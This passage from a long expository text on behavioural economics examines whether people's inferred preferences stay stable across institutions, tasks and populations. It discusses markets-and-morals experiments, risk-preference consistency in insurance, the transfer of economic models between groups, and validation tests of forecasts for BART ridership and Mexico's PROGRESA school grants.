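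The parents' answers are limited evidence for this explanation, because parents who cared little about rules for any other reason would give the same answers. With only one kingdom in the study, any other long-standing difference between the Kuba and their neighbours could also explain the result. However, a private die roll is a better measure than a survey question about rules. Players had little reason to fear punishment, so differences in the consequences they expected are less likely to explain the result.

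If both the German and the Kuba results are right, we cannot predict how an institution will change people's preferences from the behaviour it rewards alone. Living under a state that provides security may teach people to want security from the state, but parents may have less need to teach honesty when the state enforces it. A forecaster has to know which process is at work, and for most institutions nobody has measured this.

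### Do markets erode morals?

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tried to test this in the laboratory by offering people money in exchange for the life of a mouse. The mice were real, healthy and left over from animal research, and would have died without the experiment. Of 124 people who decided on their own, 46 per cent accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

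Other participants bargained in pairs. Each seller had charge of a mouse, which died if the seller and buyer agreed on how to divide 20 euros. About 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that people who decided alone in Falk and Szech's experiment did so once, while pairs bargained for ten rounds. Either the market or the repetition could have caused the difference in their choices. Falk and Szech also judged each seller by the lowest price she accepted or asked for in any round. A seller with a 10 per cent chance of giving in each round has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds, even if her values never change.

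Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the two things separately, in an experiment with 604 participants in Zurich. The potential loser was a leprosy patient in India rather than a mouse. In the market version, pairs had three minutes to agree on a division of 20 Swiss francs. If they agreed, they kept the money. Otherwise, the researchers donated 60 francs towards an operation for a patient. In the other version, one member of each pair decided alone which divisions to accept at the patient's expense. In each version, some participants played once and others ten times.

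To check that people saw this as a moral choice, the researchers asked another 62 people how most of the group would judge taking the money. All but one expected the others to call it inappropriate.

Bartling and colleagues found the same gap as Falk and Szech when they compared a single decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining, but they report that repetition caused it, not the market. They conclude that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's support the claim that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, had earlier disputed whether Falk and Szech's experiment compared a market with a non-market, and they drew the opposite conclusion from its results.

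The criticism seems right, and it refutes the original conclusion. Repetition may still matter outside the laboratory. A trader faces the same kind of choice every day, but so does an official who decides benefit claims. If repeated decisions wear down people's scruples, as the Zurich results suggest, they should do so in both jobs.

Neither experiment measured how years of buying and selling affect people. The Zurich sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, so at most they could have shown that a market setting brings out selfish behaviour. These results therefore do not contradict the higher offers that Henrich's group found in market-integrated societies.

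An older experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, which Bowles describes, did look at what people carry over from one set of rules to another. Groups of five played a game in which each member could contribute to a common fund. Under the ordinary rules, a selfish player would give nothing. For some groups, the researchers assigned the payoffs at random, which made it in everyone's own interest to give as much as possible. After eight rounds, all the groups played seven more under the ordinary rules. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, those that had played with random payoffs now gave less than those that had not, and their members said that fairness had guided them less. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the random payoffs had spared them from thinking about fairness. The effect is closer to an endogenous preference than anything in the mouse experiment, although it was tested over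 only seven rounds.

### Evidence that people are alike

There is also good evidence that people under very different institutions want much the same things. In *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) telephoned random samples of people in Moscow and New York in May 1990 and asked them the same questions about prices, inequality and incentives. The answers were more alike than different. For instance, about two-thirds of people in each city thought it unfair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when demand is high. After more than seventy years of Soviet rule, Muscovites apparently had much the same idea of a fair price as New Yorkers.

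Bowles mentions two other results that support the same conclusion. When researchers compared ultimatum offers by students in four countries, the most generous came from the United States and the former Yugoslavia, probably the most and least market-oriented of the four. In a contribution game, students in Beijing behaved just like Canadians when they were anonymous, and were less selfish than the Canadians only when everyone could see who had given what.

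These findings are compatible with the German ones. An institution may affect what people think the state owes them without changing their sense of a fair price. Two big cities may also resemble each other more than their countries do, and so may their university students.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the widest comparison, the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to repay kindness or take revenge among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Average preferences differed substantially between countries, but people in the same country differed from one another far more. The country a person lived in accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation, depending on the preference.

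Institutions can matter even when little of the variation in preferences lies between countries. The share that does measures the size of the differences between countries relative to differences among individuals, not their cause. Suppose two equally large countries average 50 and 56 on a scale of patience, and individual scores in each have a standard deviation of 10. The country accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation in patience, but a pension law could have caused the whole six-point gap. For a government forecasting total savings, the gap may matter more than the individual differences, which largely average out.

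In the fifteen-society study, group membership accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, even though mean offers ranged from 25 to 58 per cent across groups. Random error in people's answers also counts as variation within countries, so a noisy survey understates the share of variance that lies between countries.

Countries with different institutions also differ in climate, religion, income and ancestry, any of which could explain a difference in their preferences. Most countries did not get their institutions at random. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these influences, however many countries it covers.

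National borders are also a poor guide to where institutions differ. People in one country go to different schools, work under different managers and grow up under different local customs, and Kohn's research suggests that these differences affect what they value. In a comparison of countries, any such effect counts as variation within a country. Since 1990 that has included the gap between East and West Germans, which four decades of opposed economic systems may well have produced. If an institution such as money has changed people in much the same way everywhere, comparing countries cannot detect the effect.

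## Testing transfer across tasks, markets and groups of people

Comparisons of countries use averages, but forecasters usually want to reuse a model fitted to particular people's choices. They may want to predict what the same people will do in a different task, or what different people will do in the same task. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other. If commuters everywhere would pay more to save an hour of driving than an hour of queueing, a model of driving choices fitted in one town will work in the next, but it will overestimate what commuters would pay to shorten a queue. If each commuter instead values time equally in both tasks, but people in the next town value it less, the model will work for queueing in the first town and fail in the second.

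### The same household's insurance choices

Some of the best evidence on consistency across tasks comes from insurance, because the same household often buys several policies. Suppose a household can pay an extra 40 dollars a year to lower its deductible, the part of each loss it pays itself, from 500 dollars to 250. If it makes a claim once every ten years on average, the lower deductible saves it 25 dollars a year, so by accepting it pays a net 15 dollars a year on average to bear less risk. If it then refuses the same offer on another policy with the same chance of a claim, no single attitude to risk explains both choices.

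Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, tested whether the deductibles households chose for car and home insurance fit one stable attitude to risk. They rejected that hypothesis and found that many households were more averse to risk when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars. The result held under several alternative assumptions.

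The test assumes that households know their true chance of making a claim. In the example, a household that expects a claim every five years would expect to save 50 dollars a year, so it would pay the 40 dollars even if it did not mind risk. People who overestimate the danger to their homes but not to their cars would therefore look more averse to risk when insuring their homes. The result is evidence that preferences are unstable, beliefs are wrong, or both.

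Many forecasts may need only a weaker kind of consistency, in which people's attitudes to risk change between settings but their ranking stays the same. Suppose that, to avoid a given risk, Ann, Ben and Cleo would pay 5, 10 and 15 dollars more than the insurance saves them on average when insuring their cars, and 20, 25 and 30 dollars more when insuring their homes. None of them has a stable attitude to risk, but Cleo is the most cautious and Ann the least in both cases. An insurer that knew their car policies could predict who would want the most home cover, but not how much they would want.

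Einav et al. (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, looked for this kind of stable ranking among thousands of employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company. Each employee made five insurance choices, including health and disability cover, and decided how to invest a workplace pension account. Employees' choices in one kind of insurance helped to predict their choices in the others, and Einav et al. rejected the hypothesis that the choices had nothing in common. The link between insurance and pension investment was considerably weaker. In a simple model of the choices, up to 30 per cent of employees may have acted consistently across all six decisions.

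Whether risk preferences transfer from one choice to another seems to depend on the size of the stakes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) ranked households by their willingness to bear risk in five insurance choices, three about property and two about liability. The rankings were stable between choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not between choices with very different stakes. This result appeared to hold after allowing for differences in wealth and access to credit, which could make a large loss less serious for some households.

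Economists also use stability as an assumption, because it makes scarce data more informative. One choice from a short menu of deductibles fits a range of attitudes to risk. Suppose a household's choice of car policy fits any value from 1 to 4 on some scale, and its choice of home policy fits any value from 3 to 9. If we assume that its attitude is the same in both, only values from 3 to 4 remain. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) applies this approach to three lines of insurance. Its model allows for expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, and for several rival theories. The added precision is justified only if the assumption is right, so we can't cite such estimates as evidence that preferences are stable. Still, overlapping ranges show that two choices that look different may fit the same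 attitude.

### Noise can look like inconsistency

People often give different answers to the same question on different occasions because they misread it, lose concentration or have no firm view. An analyst who compares two tasks can easily mistake this noise for a difference in preferences.

Suppose each person's answer to a question about risk is her true tolerance plus an error, and that the errors vary as much as the true values do. Half the variance in the answers is then noise. If we ask a second question with the same amount of noise, the two sets of answers will have a correlation of only 0.5, even if everyone's true tolerance is identical in both. In general,

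observed correlation = true correlation × √(rA × rB)

where rA is the correlation between two attempts at task A, and rB the same for task B. If we ask each question twice, we can therefore work backwards. Suppose the two attempts at A have a correlation of 0.5, the two attempts at B have a correlation of 0.45, and answers to A have a correlation of 0.3 with answers to B. The true correlation is then 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.45), or about 0.63. What looked like a weak relationship between the tasks is a fairly strong one.

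This may explain part of the Alcoa result. The link between insurance and pension choices seemed stronger among financially sophisticated employees, who probably made fewer mistakes. But they may also have thought more about risk and so had more settled preferences.

The correction works only if the errors in different answers are unrelated. Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, gives an example of related errors from a survey by Chapman and colleagues. The survey measured people's dislike of bets with unknown odds by comparing their valuations of such a bet and a similar one with known odds. It used the same known-odds bet to measure their dislike of two-stage lotteries. Anyone who undervalued the known-odds bet by mistake would look less averse to both, and the two dislikes would seem more closely related than they are. Chapman and colleagues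 had asked for each valuation twice, so they could avoid the problem by comparing one measure from the first set of answers with the other from the second.

Asking people the same question twice does not correct for mistakes they repeat. Someone who misunderstands the question in the same way both times will appear to have a reliable preference.

A person's different preferences are only weakly related, even after correcting for noise. For 12 measures from the survey, covering matters such as risk, patience and generosity, the corrected correlations averaged about 0.17 in absolute value. This limits how much we can learn about one kind of choice from another, even with perfect measurement. It isn't evidence that preferences are unstable, because a patient person has no particular reason to be generous.

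### When the question changes the ranking

Noise should make people's choices inconsistent in both directions, but in some experiments the inconsistencies go mainly in one direction. This suggests that the way researchers ask about a preference affects the answer.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described the best-known case in 1971. Suppose one bet offers an 80 per cent chance of winning 5 euros and another offers a 10 per cent chance of winning 40, so that each is worth 4 euros on average. Many people choose the bet with the likelier, smaller prize but name a higher price for the other, a pattern called preference reversal. A person with a single ranking of the two bets would ask more for the one she would choose. A common explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they name a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they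 choose.

Suppose an analyst records only prices, and a customer asks 3.80 euros for the likely prize and 6 euros for the long shot. A model fitted to those prices predicts that she will choose the long shot. If she chooses the likely prize instead, collecting more prices won't correct the error. We can't tell from this whether her choice or her price reveals her real preference, and she may have no ranking of the bets until somebody asks her for one.

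Institutions also differ in what they require people to do. A seller at an auction has to name a price, while a shopper picks something off a shelf. The same people could rank the same goods differently in two institutions, even if both offered them on the same terms. A model could then fail to transfer even though nobody's tastes, beliefs or incentives had changed.

Buying and selling can produce a similar split. Chapman and colleagues asked people the least they would accept for a lottery ticket they owned and the most they would pay for one they did not. Aguiar found that selling prices followed a similar pattern to other choices about risk, but buying prices did not. An analyst who used both prices to measure how much people value lotteries would be combining two rather different things.

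### Hiding one kind of choice

Aguiar tested whether all of a person's choices in one set of tasks, taken together, help to predict her choices in another, whereas a correlation compares only two measures at a time. The data come from Chapman and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American adults, who each completed 26 price lists. Each row of a price list offers the same two kinds of option on slightly different terms. For example, every row might offer a choice between a lottery and a sure payment, with the payment rising from row to row. The row at which a person switches from the lottery to the payment shows roughly how much she values the lottery.

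Aguiar sorted the lists into eight kinds of choice, including known risks, delayed payments, losses and dividing money with another person. He hid all of a person's answers for one kind and predicted them from her other answers. To make the predictions, he used TabFM, a Google model already trained on artificial tables of data, without training it further. For each hidden list, he also gave the model 100 other people's answers to that list, so that it could estimate how those answers related to the others.

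The main test used 100 people whom Aguiar had set aside. Each person had one kind of choice hidden, assigned without regard to the answers, for a total of 324 hidden answers.

| Prediction | Average error, in rows | Within two rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM, with the person's own other choices | 3.54 | 50.0% |
| The typical answer of other participants | 4.29 | 40.5% |
| TabFM, with choices shuffled between people | 4.55 | 32.0% |

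The model's error was 17 per cent lower than the error from giving everyone the typical answer. With only 100 people, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Aguiar puts it between 0.3 and 1.2 rows. In a less strict analysis that hid each kind of choice in turn for all 1,000 people, the error was about 15 per cent lower overall, and lower for every kind of choice except delayed payments.

In the shuffled version, Aguiar kept all the answers to each list but reassigned them to different people, so one person's attitude to risk might be paired with another's patience. The improvement disappeared, and the predictions became worse than guessing the typical answer. The model had therefore relied on choices made by the same person, not just on which answers are common.

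This is good evidence that people are consistent in some way, but not necessarily in their preferences. All 26 lists used much the same interface. A person who tends to switch near the middle of any list, or who clicks through quickly, would also be predictable from one list to another, and shuffling would destroy that pattern too. Age, education, income and scores on reasoning tests did not help by themselves, which makes it less likely that the model was simply detecting ability, but it could still have detected habits in filling in price lists.

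Aguiar also applied the method to 37 psychological tasks that 522 people had completed. The error was about 9 per cent lower than with the typical result, and shuffling again removed the improvement. The tasks were quite different from price lists, which helps to address the worry about the interface. But many of them measured memory, reasoning or self-control, so the result is weaker evidence about what people want.

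A more serious limit for our purposes is that the model had 100 other people's answers to the list it was predicting. In an exploratory test, Aguiar withheld all such answers for the hidden kind of choice. As a share of the list's length, the error was then 0.277 for TabFM, 0.281 for a simple typical answer and 0.276 for a standard statistical method, so almost all of the improvement over the typical answer had disappeared. Forecasting behaviour under a new institution is closer to this test than to the main one, because nobody has yet made a choice under that institution.

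Aguiar then tested whether a single rule for valuing options could replace the model's complicated way of turning its internal summary of a person into a prediction. The rule kept 85 per cent of the model's improvement over the typical answer, and 78 per cent when he estimated it without any answers from the kind of choice it had to predict. In a limited sense, then, a preference did carry over from one kind of choice to another. However, the exercise hid only one list at a time, so the model often had access to a closely related list, and it again had the 100 other people's answers to the hidden list. Aguiar makes a similar reservation about policy. A model with fixed settings is still subject to the Lucas critique unless its summary of people also remains stable when payoffs and information change.

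### Three measures of transfer

A model fitted to one group of people can also be used to predict the choices of another group, whose earlier choices may not be available. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) proposed three ways to measure how well a model predicts in a new setting. Suppose a model of how people value lotteries is fitted in Paris and used in Lima, where its predictions are wrong by 12 dollars on average. The first measure is this error. The second compares it with the error of the same model fitted in Lima, say 10 dollars. The third compares it with the error of the best available method fitted in Lima, say 8 dollars.

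The transfer error is the Paris model's error, which is 12 dollars. This figure is hard to interpret by itself because even the best method is off by 8 dollars, as people in Lima disagree about what the same lottery is worth.

The normalized transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest achievable error. Here it is 12/8, or 1.5, so the imported model's error is 50% larger than that of the best local method. This measure helps us choose between models when Lima is harder to predict than another place.

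Transfer deterioration divides the transfer error by the error of the same model fitted locally. Here it is 12/10, or 1.2. It measures how much accuracy we lose by not collecting new data. Refitting the model would reduce the error from 12 to 10, but only a better kind of model could reduce it to 8.

A poor model can have low deterioration. If a model predicted that every lottery was worth nothing, refitting it would not change its predictions, so its deterioration would be exactly 1, however large its errors. Low deterioration alone also doesn't show that people in two places have the same preferences, because the model may be too crude to capture a difference between them.

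Andrews and colleagues applied the measures to 44 groups of people from 14 experimental papers. In each experiment, people stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a lottery with two possible prizes. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 answers.

The comparison included two economic theories and two machine-learning methods that use no economic theory. Expected utility theory, in the version used here, has one adjustable number, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. Cumulative prospect theory has four, because it also allows for people treating gains and losses differently and giving too much or too little weight to probabilities. One of the machine-learning methods was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one value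 for each group.

When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested each method within the same group, the machine-learning methods did slightly better than prospect theory and expected utility theory, beating both in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times that of the random forest.

The ranking of the methods changed when each was fitted to one group and tested on another. With 44 groups, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to do this. The table shows the range of results after excluding the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

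| Method | Transfer error, in dollars | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression (the other machine-learning method) | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

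All the methods sometimes transferred almost perfectly, so the ranges overlap. They differ mainly at the upper end, which is 2.62 times the best achievable error for prospect theory and 6.42 times for the random forest. The random forest did better than prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs, but seldom by much, whereas its error was occasionally more than 30 times that of prospect theory.

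Expected utility theory had the worst fit in the original group but the lowest upper end for both ratios. A forecaster who chose the method with the best fit in that group would have chosen one of the two that transferred worst.

These ranges are also forecasts for a group that nobody has studied yet. Each range covers 90 per cent of the 1,892 results, but Andrews and colleagues guarantee only 81 per cent coverage for a new group. The guarantee is lower because adding a new group to the existing 44 creates new ways to pick one group for fitting and another for testing. Only 43/45 of all the possible pairs would involve just the old groups, and they assume the worst about the rest. The guarantee is therefore 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, which is a little over 0.81.

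### Different lotteries or different people?

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest had learned the quirks of one group while the economic theories had found preferences that all the groups share. They looked only at the 30 groups from a single study in 30 countries. People in 29 of those countries valued the same 27 lotteries, and people in the other valued 23 of them. The groups therefore differed in who the people were but hardly at all in what researchers asked them.

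With the lotteries held almost constant, the ranges for transfer error became indistinguishable across the methods. The methods still differed somewhat on the two ratios, though prospect theory and the random forest were closer than before. So the advantage of the economic theories came mostly from predicting answers to lotteries that were not in the original data.

A small example from the paper shows how this happens. One group values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars, and we fit expected utility theory and a simple decision tree to that one answer. A second group values the same lottery at 4 dollars. Both methods predict 3, because neither was fitted to data showing that the second group is less averse to risk. A third group values a new lottery, with a 10 per cent chance of 20 dollars and otherwise 10 dollars, at 11 dollars. Expected utility theory applies the risk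 aversion estimated from the first group to the new prizes and predicts just under 11. The tree still predicts 3 because it was fitted to only one answer.

The full data show the same pattern. In three groups, the lotteries all had the same pair of prizes and differed only in their probabilities. When the methods were fitted to one of those groups, the random forest's error was typically about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when they were fitted to any other group. Fitting each method to three groups at once also narrowed the gap, presumably because the random forest was then trained on a wider variety of lotteries.

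This makes the result less relevant to the stability of preferences than it first appears. It shows that economic theories contain useful information about how a person's answers to different lotteries are related, but not that people in different countries have the same attitude to risk. The 30-country comparison is better evidence on that question. The theories had no advantage in transfer error there, because every method has the same problem when people answer the same question differently.

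Liang's (2025) survey of the field, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, adds a reason for caution about prospect theory's good fit. For lotteries with two prizes, the theory is flexible enough to match many patterns of answers, including patterns that no real people produce. It scores only 0.28 on a scale where 0 means that a model can fit anything. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more possible prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence. Liang, who also co-wrote the transfer study, mentions similar results from research on cash payments to poor families, but says that economists need more evidence to know how widely the finding holds.

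### Is a new institution another random draw?

The 81 per cent guarantee assumes that settings are random draws from one population, so that if all 45 groups were shuffled, nothing would distinguish the new one from the rest. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive. Researchers don't choose where to run experiments at random, and the places that agree to take part may differ from those that refuse. The guarantee also depends on how a setting is defined. If it is a group of participants, the next one may come from a paper already in the collection, whereas defining it as a paper means the next one must be a new paper. Andrews and colleagues tried both definitions and found a similar pattern, although with only 14 papers the guarantee fell to 65 per cent.

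They also relax the assumption. Suppose the new setting comes from a different population, in which some kinds of setting are more common than in the old one and others less so. An analyst who knows which kinds are more common can give them more weight in the calculation. If no kind of setting is more than Γ times as common in either population as in the other, the guarantee for 44 settings becomes

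2 × 0.95 × 43 / (44 + Γ²) − 1

When Γ is 1, the two populations are the same and the guarantee is the original 81 per cent. It falls to 70 per cent when Γ is 2 and to 54 per cent when Γ is 3. When Γ reaches about 6, there is no guarantee.

The comparison between methods is more robust than the guarantee. Andrews and colleagues looked for the least favourable weights for each method separately. For any limit on Γ, the upper end of the range was no higher for prospect theory than for the random forest on all three measures. But these weightings only vary the proportions of the same 44 groups.

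A new institution presents this difficulty. Suppose a council wants to forecast the effect of a road toll from records of 44 towns where the roads are free. It can give more weight to towns of the same size or with similar incomes, but not to towns with a toll, because the data include none. In the formula, Γ is infinite because a kind of setting that never occurs in the old population is certain to occur in the new one.

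The lottery experiments have the same gap. They cover many countries, languages and levels of income, but in all of them a researcher asked people what guaranteed sum they would value as much as a lottery. Nobody was buying insurance from a company or risking a job or reputation by choosing badly. Applying a model of a French group to a Vietnamese one therefore tests whether the two populations are alike much more than it tests whether either would keep the same attitude to risk under other rules.

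Andrews and colleagues say that behaviour before and after a policy change is unlikely to meet their assumption, because the two periods are not interchangeable. Their method could still work if each draw were a pair of periods, one before a change and one after. With data from many towns that had introduced tolls, we could fit a model to each town's traffic before the toll, measure its error in predicting traffic afterwards, and use those errors to judge a forecast for the next town. The towns would have to be alike in the relevant ways, and we would need records from before and after each toll.

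## Testing forecasts of behaviour under new rules

The most direct test of whether inferred preferences are stable is to record a forecast of how people will behave under new rules before those rules take effect, then compare it with what they do. Economists have seldom had the chance to do this. Three of the best-known attempts concern a railway, a school grant and a school admissions system.

### How to run the test

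Suppose the council has never charged for the motorway and is about to introduce its three-euro toll. While the road is free, 71 per cent of commuters take it, so its advantage is worth 0.9. From the way commuters respond to parking charges, the analyst estimates that each euro takes 0.3 off the value of a route. The test then has four steps:

1. Fit the preference model to choices made under the old rules.
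2. Publish the forecast, along with every other assumption behind it, such as future travel times. Here three euros cancel the whole 0.9, so the forecast is that 50 per cent will take the motorway.
3. Introduce the toll and count the cars.
4. Compare the count with the forecast, and with rival forecasts published at the same time.

An analyst who already knows the outcome can try several models and report the one that fits. Pathak and Shi (2018) add in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* that even hearing about the outcome second-hand could unconsciously influence how someone builds a model.

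The preference model's forecast should be compared with the forecast that nothing will change, which here is 71 per cent. It should also be compared with a forecast from a method that doesn't try to infer preferences, such as a rule of thumb or the average fall in traffic when other towns introduced tolls. If the preference model isn't more accurate than these, even a very small error is little evidence that it has captured what people want.

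Now suppose that 55 per cent take the motorway. To find out why the forecast was wrong, the analyst can replace its assumptions with the facts, one at a time. Perhaps the toll thinned the traffic, so the motorway now saves eleven minutes instead of nine. At 0.1 a minute, the extra two minutes add 0.2 to the motorway's value, and the old model, given the correct travel time, predicts 55 per cent. In that case the analyst had the preferences right and only the travel time wrong. To check beliefs, the analyst can ask commuters what they think each route costs and how long it takes, and use their answers in place of the true figures.

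If an error remains after these corrections, the preferences may have changed, or the formula may have been wrong from the start. The analyst can refit the model to choices made under the toll. If the refitted model predicts no better than the old one, the old estimates were good enough for this forecast.

These checks are worth making even when the forecast is right, because two errors can cancel out.

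### What a forecast needs

Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that an analyst can forecast the effect of a policy without knowing everything about how people choose. The analyst needs only the quantities that the forecast depends on, provided that the policy doesn't change them. Which quantities are needed depends on the policy.

If the toll had varied between one and five euros for years, the analyst could plot traffic against the toll and use the plot to estimate traffic at four euros, without any theory of what commuters want. No such record exists for the first toll, so the analyst has to use the response to parking charges and assume that paying an extra euro matters equally to commuters in both cases.

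Even then, the analyst doesn't need to know why commuters like the motorway unless the toll changes one of the reasons. Suppose, as before, that 0.5 of the motorway's advantage comes from the route suggestion on people's phones. If the toll doesn't affect the suggestion, the analyst only needs to know the total advantage. But if the app stops suggesting toll roads, the motorway loses the 0.5 as well, and only 38 per cent of commuters will take it. To forecast that, the analyst would have had to know how much the suggestion was worth.

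Raising the toll from three euros to four changes the value of a variable that is already in the data. Behaviour is harder to forecast under a rule with no precedent, such as one that lets residents vote each month on who may use the town road. No past choice shows how commuters feel about asking their neighbours for permission. The first toll is an intermediate case, because commuters have never been charged for the road but are used to paying for other things.

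Rawat and Rust note that models without preferences can make some forecasts if past policies varied enough, whereas inferred preferences make it possible to forecast behaviour under policies with no close precedent. However, forecasts for these policies are the hardest to check against past data.

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a way to make such assumptions explicit as part of their work on transportability. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, for example from income and the toll to the choice of route. The analyst then adds a square marker pointing to each variable that may arise differently in the new setting. If a variable has no marker, the analyst is assuming that it depends on its causes in the same way as before. The analyst can use the diagram to work out whether the old data are enough for the forecast and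 what new data to collect.

In the simplest case, only the mix of people differs. The forecast is then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where y is the choice, x is the rule, z is a characteristic such as income, and the star marks the new setting. The expression do(x) means that somebody imposes the rule, and Σ sums over the values of z. For example, suppose that 60 per cent of high earners and 30 per cent of low earners use the motorway in a town that has introduced a toll. If a fifth of commuters in the next town are high earners, the forecast there is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30, or 36 per cent.

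If commuters in the next town may also resent tolls more, the analyst has to add a marker pointing to the choice of route, and the formula no longer applies. The diagram shows that a forecast of 36 per cent assumes commuters there don't resent tolls more, but not whether that assumption is true. If no town has yet tried the rule, there are no figures like the 60 and the 30, so the analyst has to estimate them with a preference model.

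### A new railway in San Francisco

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). Officials forecast that it would carry about 15 per cent of journeys to work. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened, fitted logit models to their choices, and interviewed commuters again in 1975. According to McFadden's article in Access Magazine (2002), his team predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent.

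This success helped make random utility models standard in transport planning. An earlier and less favourable account, Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977), describes a model fitted to 771 workers, who drove alone, shared a car, or took a bus that they reached on foot or by car. Nobody had yet used BART, so Train treated it as a combination of features that commuters already had views on, such as time on board, waiting time, walking time and fares. He assumed that anything he had not measured was the same for BART reached on foot as for a bus reached on foot.

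| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The model predicted a total share of 12.3 per cent for BART, nearly twice the actual 6.8. Its error of 5.5 percentage points was smaller than the official forecast's, but only slightly smaller than the 6.8-point error from predicting that nobody would use BART.

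Train then removed the option of walking to BART, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares. The predicted share for BART became 6.3 per cent and the actual share 6.2 per cent. McFadden's published figures for driving alone, sharing a car and taking the bus also match this second calculation, so the famous comparison appears to be the one Train made after he knew where the first had gone wrong. The sample was also small, since four people made up 0.63 per cent of it, which implies about 635 people, of whom about 43 used BART. *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (Pathak and Shi, 2014) quotes McFadden as saying that his team was lucky to be so accurate.

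The errors seem to have come mostly from the way the model described the options. When Train fitted models to choices made after BART opened, he found no significant difference between BART and buses in how commuters valued time spent on board, waiting or walking. But walking to BART was less popular than its measured features implied, so something he had not measured put people off. He also suspected his data on walking times, which came from a plan for 1980 that included extra bus lines, so the walks to bus stops looked too short and the buses too attractive.

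Train called this diagnosis tentative. He also considered whether the error came from the logit assumption that a new option leaves the odds between existing ones unchanged. The model had overpredicted public transport as a whole by 37 per cent. The assumption was probably not the main problem, because two models without it still overpredicted public transport by 35 and 22 per cent.

McFadden says in Access Magazine that his team was "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, partly because it overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. This apparent mistake about preferences is not evidence that BART changed them, because commuters may always have disliked whatever was wrong with walking to the stations, and data on buses could not have revealed that.

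### Paying families to send children to school

In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid mothers in poor rural households if their children attended school regularly. The government chose 320 of 506 villages at random to join first, and the other 186 joined about two years later. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) estimated a model using data on families who were not receiving grants, either because their village had to wait or because the programme had not yet begun. It then used the model to forecast how many children would attend school in the villages that joined first.

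None of the families in these data had yet received such a grant, so Todd and Wolpin relied on differences in what children could earn. Take a family with an income of 1,000 pesos a month, not counting a child who could earn 300. With a government grant of 100 pesos for attending school, the family will have 1,100 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. A family with no grant, an income of 1,100 and a child who could earn 200 faces the same two amounts. If only the amounts matter, the second family's behaviour shows what the first will do.

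For girls aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that the grants would raise attendance by up to 10.1 percentage points. The actual increase was between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on how Todd and Wolpin measured it. The model predicted similar increases for boys, but the actual increases were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. For boys, it would therefore have been hard to make a more accurate forecast than no change.

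The model's predictions of attendance under the programme were within one percentage point of actual attendance for both girls and boys. This is limited evidence of the model's accuracy, because most of these children would have gone to school without the programme. The sample was also small (223 girls and 262 boys), so chance alone could have moved either figure by about three points. Among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, the model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

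The errors do not seem to arise because families in the villages that had to wait kept children in school in the expectation of later grants. Such expectations should have affected attendance in 1998 but not in 1997, before the programme reached any of the villages, and the model fitted both years about equally well. The choice of families may have mattered more. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without land, and when they included families with land, the actual effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls.

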